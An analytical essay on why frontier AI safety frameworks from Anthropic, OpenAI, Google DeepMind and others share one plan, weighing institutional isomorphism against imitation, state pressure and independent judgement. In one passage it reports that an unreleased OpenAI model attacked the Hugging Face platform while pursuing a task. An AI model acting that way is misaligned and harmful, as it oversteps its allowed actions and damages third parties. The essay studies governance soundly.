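# Why Western frontier AI safety frameworks look alike: institutional isomorphism and its rivals

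## What is a frontier safety framework, and how did the form spread?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. "Frontier" means the most advanced models of the day. "Severe" usually means harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major attack on infrastructure, as opposed to wrong answers or offensive text. Companies began publishing these policies before any law required it, under names such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier governance framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By March 2025 twelve developers had one, ten of them Western, and all the documents followed much the same plan.

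Sociologists have several explanations for why organisations come to resemble one another. Organisations with the same problem may find the same workable answer. They may also copy one another, give in to the same authorities or take advice from the same professionals, and so grow alike because resemblance brings acceptance, a process called institutional isomorphism. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about texts, dates and conduct, starting with what the documents contain.

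### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, divides the frameworks into nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six ideas cover most of their content: threat model, capability threshold, evaluation, safeguards, halting condition and oversight.

A threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. In a typical one, a person with some science training but no experience of weapons uses the model as a tutor and troubleshooter to make a pathogen he could not have made alone. METR finds that automated AI research and attacks on computer systems are also among the most common threat models. Automated research is less obviously catastrophic, but Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that models doing the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that every other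 threat arrives very quickly.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model's help starts to matter. Anthropic's current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. Help has to be measured against a baseline, since a determined amateur can already learn a good deal from a library. OpenAI, in wording reproduced by METR, uses the tools available in 2021. In earlier wording, quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

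Evaluations are tests of whether a model has reached a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task when they have the model. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so many companies promise "full elicitation", meaning their testers will try to draw out everything the model can do.

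Safeguards come in two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any restrictions. Deployment measures limit what ordinary users can get out of it. On the page where it logs changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps the plan for deployment measures that it drew up in October 2024, and the plan gives an idea of what this involves:

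- access controls that vary with the customer
- classifiers (smaller models that screen text) checking questions and answers as they pass
- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a rapid response when someone finds a way round the rest

On the security side, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval before anyone could touch the weights.

The halting condition, the part of a framework with the most obvious cost to a company, applies when a model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. Meta wrote in its first framework that it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) went further, opening with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.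 Anthropic changed this in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to carrying out the industry-wide part alone.

Oversight means someone other than the team building the model checks the work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

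### One threshold, from test to consequence

The fullest public example comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

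In early August 2026 OpenAI evaluated Astra, an unreleased model, and saw large gains in cybersecurity and in coding with little supervision. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Although it had no proof that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused its internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The new controls included isolating the workloads from the network and a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

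On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company released it with stronger safeguards.

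The sequence follows the plan closely: a threshold written in advance, a test, a doubt, a pause, and new safeguards. But the framework probably doesn't explain all of it. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task, and OpenAI would have had reason to tighten its controls even without a framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in the Free Press Journal, reports OpenAI's position that the breach was only part of the reason. The company also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023.

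### How the form spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. The first three companies to adopt it were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) is dated 17 May 2024.

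In the same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), each promising to publish a framework by the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. When METR published the first edition of its *Common Elements* in August 2024, it could cite detailed policies from only three of the sixteen, all of them older than the commitments.

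Companies rushed to publish just before the deadline. According to a copy of METR's index from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, Meta published on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February. Google DeepMind (2025), one of the first three companies with a framework, revised its own on 4 February. Amazon and Cohere also published that month. The draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the date 20 February in its file name, which is after the summit. The other two of the later seven are Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and NVIDIA, the chip maker.

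By March 2025, after the rush around the Paris summit, METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. Its list had the same twelve in December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a critical assessment from that month, also covers twelve developers.

| Company | First framework | First published | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
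| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Original text, as of December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | Original text, as of March 2026 |
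| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Original text, as of December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Original text, as of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | Later version without the "draft" label, by December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Original text, as of December 2025 |

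The companies at the top of the table have made most of the revisions. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind released version 3.0 in September 2025 and added another type of capability level in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta renamed its document in April 2026 and, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), described the result as a more rigorous version of the original. OpenAI's promised rewrite did not appear among the company's *Safety* posts between 7 October and 9 November 2026. The evidence is older and thinner for the companies with an original text in the last column, because it rests only on METR's index, which listed no update for them.

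California and the European Union now have rules on what large developers must publish about severe risks. Some companies have responded with a second document, which makes it harder to call any one document the version in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit those rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026. The table leaves out these second documents because companies wrote them to meet a legal requirement, and the puzzle concerns what companies wrote before that requirement existed.

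### The signatories that did not publish

Signing in Seoul did not always lead to a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories without one: the Chinese developers 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, the French company Mistral AI, the American company Inflection AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two more had published other documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. About ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had done roughly what they promised.

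Any explanation based on government pressure has to account for this uneven response, since all twenty signatories made the same promise. The unevenness also weakens a claim by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of the largest Western developers, that twelve companies publishing frameworks amount to a "growing industry consensus". The Forum cited the twelve alongside the sixteen original signatories and did not mention the signatories that had not published a framework.

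It is harder to establish where the six stand now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison by a group that campaigns on AI risk, ranked Mistral last on safety and gave it a failing grade. xAI also failed despite having a framework, so Mistral's grade cannot be attributed simply to its lack of one. For the other five, the latest firm evidence dates from December 2025, and some may have published frameworks since.

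Two of the twelve publishers are not Western: G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The ten Western companies share many of the same regulators, investors and critics, and staff move between them. G42 and Naver are outside most of that, but they signed the same commitments and could read the same published examples. If their frameworks follow the common plan, the Western surroundings cannot be the whole cause. The comparison is limited, though, because it includes only two companies, and both published after the first three publishers had shown what such a document looks like.

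Between September 2023 and March 2025, ten companies published the same unusual kind of document. They included a search company, a social media company, two cloud providers, a chip maker and several AI start-ups. In each document, the company describes the circumstances in which its own product would be too dangerous to handle in the normal way. The Seoul deadline explains much of the timing of the later seven documents, but not those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which came out months before the summit. The deadline also doesn't by itself explain why the companies that met it chose such a similar form.

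## What is institutional isomorphism, and what would it predict here?

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organisations grow alike to win acceptance. Unlike ordinary learning, it need not make them any better at their work. ("Isomorphism" comes from the Greek for sameness of form.) The theory might explain why the safety frameworks share a common plan, which the Seoul deadline does not explain. Sociologists do not seem to have applied it to the frameworks yet. Any test must use evidence gathered for other purposes, so it helps to settle beforehand what the theory implies and what would count against it.

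### Weber's question and the organisational field

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber asked why bureaucracy, with its written rules, fixed offices and trained officials, was taking over modern life. His main answer was competition. A firm run by calculable rules would beat one that was not, and competing states faced a similar choice. According to the summary of *Institutional Isomorphism*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast, Weber feared that people could neither escape this form of control nor slow it down. In English, this condition is known as the "iron cage".

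In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations were still growing more alike even though bureaucracy was already the standard form, so market competition could no longer be the main cause. They attributed this mainly to the state and the professions. Paradoxically, they argued, managers who try to change their organisations for sensible reasons end up making them more similar.

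DiMaggio and Powell kept the older explanation, which they called competitive isomorphism. Where many firms compete freely, those with an inferior form lose business and disappear. There is little sign that this kind of competition has shaped safety frameworks. No developer has obviously failed for lack of one, and Mistral, which had none in December 2025, was still operating the following summer. A looser version of the idea, that each company worked out the same answer for itself, remains a serious rival. Sociologists would call this functional convergence.

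Institutional isomorphism happens inside an organisational field, the set of organisations that deal with, watch and judge one another in one area of activity. DiMaggio and Powell include suppliers, customers and regulators in the field, as well as firms that make similar products. The frontier AI field therefore includes NVIDIA, which sells chips; the governments that ran the Seoul summit; METR, which tests models; the Frontier Model Forum; and outside groups that grade the companies, such as the Future of Life Institute. A developer might care about the opinions of any of these organisations, as well as those of its competitors.

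Fields form by degrees. DiMaggio and Powell look for four signs:

- the organisations deal with one another more often
- some of them come to dominate, and coalitions appear
- each has more information to keep up with
- the members come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise

All four signs of a field are easy to find in frontier safety after 2023. Sixteen companies signed the same promise in Seoul, the largest Western developers had an association, and METR kept an index of everyone's policies. So the theory can at least be applied here, although the existence of a field doesn't show that it caused its members' documents to match.

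### Three pressures toward likeness

DiMaggio and Powell describe three ways in which a field makes its members alike.

Coercive pressure comes from organisations on which others depend. The simplest case is a law, as when a manufacturer installs pollution controls because regulations demand them. But organisations may also conform to avoid displeasing someone powerful. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives a first-hand account of consultants working with WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government money, after the Reagan administration had slashed its funding. The station was under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington. This informal pressure matters for AI because the Seoul commitments were voluntary. A government that can't yet fine a company may still be able to regulate it later,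 buy from it, or embarrass it at a summit.

Mimetic pressure is imitation under uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what will work copies one that seems to be doing well, which takes less effort than working out its own answer and is easier to defend if things go wrong. DiMaggio and Powell's largest example is late nineteenth-century Japan, whose government sent officers abroad to study the French army and courts and the British navy and postal system. They also describe a public television station that adopted the divisional structure of a business corporation. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, but they expected corporate sponsors and partners to see it as a sign that the station had become businesslike. Imitation can also be unintentional, since employees carry habits from one employer to the next and consultants sell similar advice to several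 clients.

Normative pressure comes from professions. People who went through the same training, read the same work and belong to the same networks tend to see problems the same way, wherever they work. If companies hire from that pool and from one another, their policies will converge even if they don't copy one another's documents and nobody orders them to converge. In frontier safety the pool is small, and staff move between the companies.

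DiMaggio and Powell warned that the three types are analytical and not always distinct in practice. At Seoul, for example, a government hosted the event, the companies could see who else was signing, and experts had already worked out what a framework should contain, so one signature could reflect all three pressures.

### Where likeness should be strongest

The 1983 article ends with a dozen hypotheses about when organisations will converge most, or fastest. Each links more of some condition to more similarity, and several of the conditions fit frontier AI closely.

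One condition is uncertainty about methods. The less sure an organisation is how its methods lead to its goals, the more it will imitate organisations it considers successful. A developer writing a framework in 2024 had very little evidence of what worked. No company's safeguards had prevented an AI-assisted pandemic, because there had been no such attempt to prevent, and nobody could say with confidence how much security would keep a determined government from stealing a model's weights. Without such evidence, developers could judge success only by reputation, and the respected examples were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

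Ambiguous goals should have the same effect. DiMaggio and Powell give two reasons. An organisation whose purpose is vague or disputed depends more on appearances for its reputation, and members who disagree about the goal often find it easier to copy someone else's answer than to settle the argument. A phrase like "acceptable risk" leaves room for such arguments. A company's researchers, lawyers and sales staff could all support a framework while hoping for different things from it.

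Institutional isomorphism predicts that organisations converge faster when they can see fewer alternative models. In August 2024 METR had only three detailed policies to compare, all with the same outline, so a company looking for a different way to write one would have found almost nothing. The hypothesis fits the rush of February 2025, though the approaching deadline would have produced a rush too.

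Dealings with the state should make a field more uniform, because governments prefer written rules and expect the organisations they deal with to have them. The more an organisation's managers take part in trade and professional associations, the more it should resemble others in its field. This last hypothesis is the easiest to test, because some of the ten Western publishers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and others do not.

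Frontier AI scores high on all of these conditions, so the theory predicts the strong similarity we see among the frameworks. But we can't tell from a single field that meets every condition which ones caused the similarity. That requires variation, which can come from differences between companies (in membership, size or exposure to governments), differences between parts of the documents, or changes over time.

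### Policies as ceremony

In an older paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes, written goals and procedures, from what people there do all day. They thought much of this structure exists because society has come to regard it as proper, rather than to coordinate work, as the standard view held.

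They called such beliefs "myths", without implying that the beliefs were false. A myth in their sense is a rule that presents a social purpose as a technical problem and lays down the right way to solve it. People accept the rule as legitimate without checking whether it works. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence whether or not anybody enforces it. Another is economic forecasting. Even if nobody in the firm reads or believes the forecasts, they reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

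Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation that leaves out an element outsiders regard as proper, or invents its own structure, lacks an account of itself that others will readily accept, and so is more open to claims that it is negligent or irrational. An AI company that devised an original safety policy in early 2025 would have had to explain it to journalists, officials and customers, while one with capability thresholds and evaluations could rely on an explanation that others had already given. Even using the familiar vocabulary would have helped. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we would also expect organisations to adopt accepted structures without evidence that they are effective, and there could hardly have been any such evidence for frameworks by 2025.

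Meyer and Rowan also explain the gap between policy and practice. General rules often suit particular situations badly, and an organisation that enforced them strictly would lose efficiency or expose its own failures. They say it could refuse the rules and lose support, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't work, or promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate. The more stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the formal structure but doesn't make actual work follow it. Its goals become vague, and it stops collecting data that might embarrass it, as when hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates.

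Institutional isomorphism predicts that organisations in a decoupled industry will look similar on paper but differ a good deal in what they do.

Another prediction is that organisations will try to keep inspection to a minimum, because inspection implies that people may not be acting competently and in good faith. Outsiders often go along with this. Meyer and Rowan describe accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments that take credentials and vague goals at face value because checking would be more trouble. The frameworks don't fit this prediction easily, since they consist largely of promises to run tests. A defender of the theory could answer that the paper allows for ceremonial inspection, in which the organisation goes through the motions of evaluating itself. But then the relevant evidence is whether outsiders can see the tests and whether the results ever lead to a setback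 for the company. OpenAI's pause on Astra is one such setback, although the framework may not have been the only reason for it.

Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling in organisations whose output is hard for outsiders to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can find it defective. Nobody can discredit a high-school graduate in the same way, so a school depends far more on having the right curriculum and certificates. An AI developer seems to fit both cases. Customers find out quickly whether a model writes good code, while almost nobody outside the company can tell whether it would resist a skilled attacker seeking help to make a pathogen. On this reasoning, one would expect developers to control product quality closely but connect their safety policies more loosely to their work.

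Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well, and they insisted that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent". Employees who publicly commit to a policy may work harder to make things work behind the scenes. So a framework that began as a show of responsibility could give a company's safety team something to hold its managers to.

### Early and late adopters

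Two studies gave the theory much of its standing, and both examine when organisations adopted a practice. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, followed the spread of civil service reform through 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. Reform meant hiring officials by examination and protecting them from dismissal when the party in power changed. It spread fast in states that required it of their cities. Where cities could choose, those with features such as a large immigrant population, which reformers associated with machine politics, were more likely to adopt it in the early decades. Later, these features predicted little. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted reform to deal with their own problems, and that later ones did so because people had come to expect it of a properly run city.

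The second conclusion is weaker than the first because nobody measured the expectation. Tolbert and Zucker inferred it from the failure of the other explanations. But the cities with the strongest need might have adopted already, leaving only cities that their data could not tell apart.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, came closer to the motive by examining the content of what organisations adopted. They used surveys and archival records on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for continuous improvement that came from manufacturing. Early adopters adapted it to their own circumstances and became more efficient. Late adopters tended to use the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. Ties to other hospitals helped early adopters tailor the programme, but later passed on the standard version.

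If the frameworks followed the same pattern, the first three companies would have worked out policies for problems they actually had, as the early hospitals did, and the later seven would have accepted the standard package, as the late hospitals did. The early texts should then differ from one another in ways that suit each company, and the later texts should keep closer to the norm.

Ten companies are far too few for the statistics that either study used. The early texts may also have drawn on a common source, since METR had described the form before Anthropic used it, and in that case there was a standard package from the start. A company that waited until 2025 may have done so because its models were not close to dangerous in 2023, not because it was conforming. Later research on the same hospital practice also blurs the line between sincere pioneers and conforming latecomers. *Institutionalization,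 Framing, and Diffusion* (Kennedy and Fiss, 2009) argues that economic and social considerations interact, and that early and late adopters alike respond to how people present and interpret the decision, so either group can want both to do well and to look good.

### What critics say about the theory

Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, studied how researchers had used the widely cited 1983 article. They examined 26 journal articles that had tried to measure one or more of its three pressures. Mimicry received a disproportionate share of the attention, while coercion and professional norms received little. Some of the findings that researchers attributed to mimicry were just as compatible with the other two pressures. Firms that adopt a practice after many of their neighbours have may be copying them, but they may equally be answering to the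 same bank or government, or hiring from the same schools.

Mizruchi and Fein's warning against reading too much into apparent imitation applies closely here, because imitation is the first explanation that occurs to anyone who finds the same plan in Anthropic's policy and then in a later company's.

The measured effects of these pressures are also modest. Heugens and Lander (2009), in *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, pooled the results of more than a hundred studies and found that coercive, mimetic and normative pressure each made organisations more alike on average, but that most of the variation in what organisations did had other sources. Conformity was associated with better performance as well as a better reputation, so a company that conforms is not necessarily doing so for show.

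*Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (Oliver, 1991) objects that the theory makes organisations too passive, and sets out five ways they respond to outside pressure: acquiescing, compromising, avoiding, defying and manipulating. The twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments that published a framework probably acquiesced, while IBM's summary of its existing practices looks more like a compromise. The six that had published nothing by December 2025 may have been avoiding the demand, though a shortage of staff would look the same from outside. Manipulation means trying to change the demand itself. Meyer and Rowan had already described powerful firms building their own procedures into public rules, as car makers influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. In such cases, a company's practices resemble the law because the law followed them.

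Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, goes further and argues that the theory's focus on convergence overlooks how institutions grow apart. He argues that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can produce difference as well as similarity. For instance, people who imitate a foreign model then adapt it, so two borrowers may end up further from each other than from the original. Applying this to the frameworks means examining their differences as carefully as their similarities, since someone who collects only the similarities will always find isomorphism.

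### Why likeness alone settles nothing

Suppose every framework discusses biological weapons. Companies could be imitating Anthropic, which did so first. Governments, whose officials worry about biological attacks, could have pressed companies to include the subject, or outside experts who had studied it for years could have advised them to. Companies might also have looked at the evidence separately and judged biology to be the most serious danger. And a company that wanted to appear responsible with little effort would surely mention the threat everyone had heard of.

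An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. If, to use invented numbers, imitation and independent judgement would each give a 90% chance that a framework covers biological weapons, finding the topic there leaves the odds between them unchanged. But a chip maker's framework might contain a clause that makes sense only for a company running a public chatbot. If imitation would produce such a clause 20% of the time and independent judgement 1% of the time, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by twenty. Teachers use the same reasoning when they treat identical strange mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than identical right answers.

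So the useful evidence consists of details on which the explanations disagree. Three of the five candidates correspond to DiMaggio and Powell's pressures: imitation is mimetic, state pressure is coercive, and the influence of shared advisers is normative. Shared judgement is the functional rival. Signalling, the attempt to convince others of one's good intentions, overlaps with Meyer and Rowan's ceremony, except that a signaller chooses the message deliberately, while people who follow a ceremony may take it for granted. (Economists add that a signal is convincing only when an insincere company would find it too expensive to send.)

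| Explanation | What likeness should follow | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The example of a prestigious company | Later texts reproduce an earlier one, including details that fit the borrower badly | Later companies depart from the model wherever their own business differs |
| State pressure | Deadlines and legal exposure | Companies publish just before deadlines, use the terms governments set, and match less where they have less to fear from the law | The common features are older than any government's request for them |
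| Shared advisers | Membership and advice | Companies with the same association or outside experts match more closely than the rest | Companies outside those circles match just as closely |
| Shared judgement | The evidence about risk | Companies give reasons for their thresholds and revise them when the evidence changes | Thresholds stay put when evidence changes, or change when only the competition has |
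| Signalling | Visibility and low cost | Likeness is greatest in parts that outsiders notice and that cost the company little | Likeness extends to expensive promises that outsiders can check, and companies keep them |

More than one row can apply to the same framework. A government's deadline could determine when a company writes its framework, a rival's document could provide the outline, and the company's own researchers could set the threshold for biology. A fair test therefore has to examine each part of a framework separately.

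Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. Dates and wording are public, and so is some of the membership. Reasons are harder to check, because a company can copy a threshold first and justify it afterwards, and it can copy good reasons too. An odd detail in a later text can also mislead, if the company got it from an adviser who had worked with the earlier author. This makes revisions especially useful. When new evidence about a risk arrives without a new law or a rival's announcement, a company has reason to change its text only if it is following the evidence rather than just the other companies.

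## How alike are the frameworks?

The ten Western frameworks are most alike in outline and somewhat less alike in the risks they cover. They differ a good deal in how much the companies promise. An explanation has to fit this whole pattern, so a theory that predicts either near-copies or unrelated documents would fail.

### Counting the elements

The simplest measure comes from METR, which checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements in its December 2025 edition: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of model capabilities, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a plan for updating the policy.

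Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had all nine. The later seven had 48 out of a possible 63, or 76%. Meta and Microsoft had nine each, Amazon eight, Magic seven, xAI six, NVIDIA five and Cohere four. The two companies outside the West were just as uneven, with nine for G42 and five for Naver.

The first three companies' perfect scores are unsurprising, because METR drew up its original list in August 2024 by describing what their policies had in common. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks since then, so their scores do at least show that they kept every element. The count measures only how much of that original plan each framework contains, so later companies get no credit for anything the first three didn't do. NVIDIA, for example, rates a risk by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability, and METR's list has no element for this.

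The 76% probably makes the later seven look better than they are. All seven have weight security, deployment safeguards, accountability and an update plan, which together account for 28 of their 48 points. Almost any software company could fill in those headings without thinking about catastrophes. Under weight security, Cohere lists measures such as multifactor authentication, code reviews and bug bounties, which a business would want anyway.

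The remaining five elements (thresholds, the two halting conditions, elicitation and the timetable) are much more specific to frontier safety. The later seven have 20 out of a possible 35, or 57%, but they vary widely. Meta and Microsoft have all five, Amazon four, Magic three, xAI two, NVIDIA one and Cohere none. The top three are all members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The count is also out of date. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a third version that no longer promises to pause unilaterally. The index of METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1, but METR does not seem to have repeated the count. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. As far as anyone has recorded, the number of developers publishing frameworks has not grown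 either. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected framework texts up to the summer of 2026 and still covered twelve developers.

Anthropic might lose one or both of its halting elements in a new count. If nothing else had changed, the first three would still have at least 25 of 27, so the finding about outlines doesn't depend much on the missing update.

### Which risks the companies cover

The table follows METR's December 2025 list and the accompanying excerpts, and has a column for each of the three most common threat models.

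| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Five areas still under research, including autonomous replication |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Autonomous replication |
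| Meta | Yes | Yes | Only as a factor in other tests | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of advanced autonomy | None |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| G42 | Biological only | Yes | No | None |
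| Naver | Yes | Not named | No | Loss of control |

Nine of the ten Western companies cover biological or chemical weapons, and all ten cover cyberattacks in some form, though Cohere covers only malware. These two risks are the shared core. Only six companies treat automated AI research as a risk in its own right, including all of the first three and three of the later seven.

Cohere's framework departs furthest from the rest. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and most of the harms it lists are ones a business customer might face in ordinary use. Few companies justify their choice of risks, but Cohere explains that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature.

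Anthropic is a less obvious exception. In version 2.2 it described a worrying level of cyber ability but put off setting a threshold, and according to Anterola and colleagues it dropped the category in version 3.0 but continued to test for it. A few months later, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber danger. Two of the first three companies were thus treating one of the most widely shared risks in nearly opposite ways.

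A "yes" in the table can also mean quite different things. These are some of the lines that companies have drawn for biology:

- Amazon's threshold is a model that can teach a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, to produce and deploy a weapon reliably.
- Magic worries about a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, or an expert who could make a new kind of threat.
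- Microsoft grades models from low to critical. A model is high-risk if it gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a moderate scientific education with a known one.
- xAI requires that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment.

Amazon, Magic and Microsoft base their thresholds on what a model could help someone do. xAI's limit concerns what the model will answer, so a very knowledgeable model could pass if it refused often enough. That is closer to a test of safeguards than to a capability threshold in the other companies' sense, yet METR counts xAI as having thresholds.

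The differences in cybersecurity are subtler. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model would cause compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They still think the two describe roughly the same harm, and they tried to convert both into expected extra damage per year. Many of the numbers they used are illustrative assumptions, so the calculation shows that a conversion is possible, not where the threshold should be. They found too little evidence to do the same for biology.

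Automated AI research was the easiest risk to compare across the first three companies' frameworks. Anterola and colleagues proposed a single test, whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its existing trend, and found that it covered all three companies' wording. Whether companies agree that a risk belongs in a framework is evidently a separate question from whether they agree on its threshold.

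### How much the companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to score the strength of the frameworks' commitments. To judge them by the standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, its researchers turned practices from those industries into 65 criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (which covers security and other safeguards), and governance. The headings count equally towards the total score, but the criteria within them have different weights.

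A company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the company didn't mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies. The twelve frameworks received 780 scores in total, and the team published its reasoning for each.

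The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table sets them beside METR's element counts.

| Company | Elements present, out of nine | Overall strength score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
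| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

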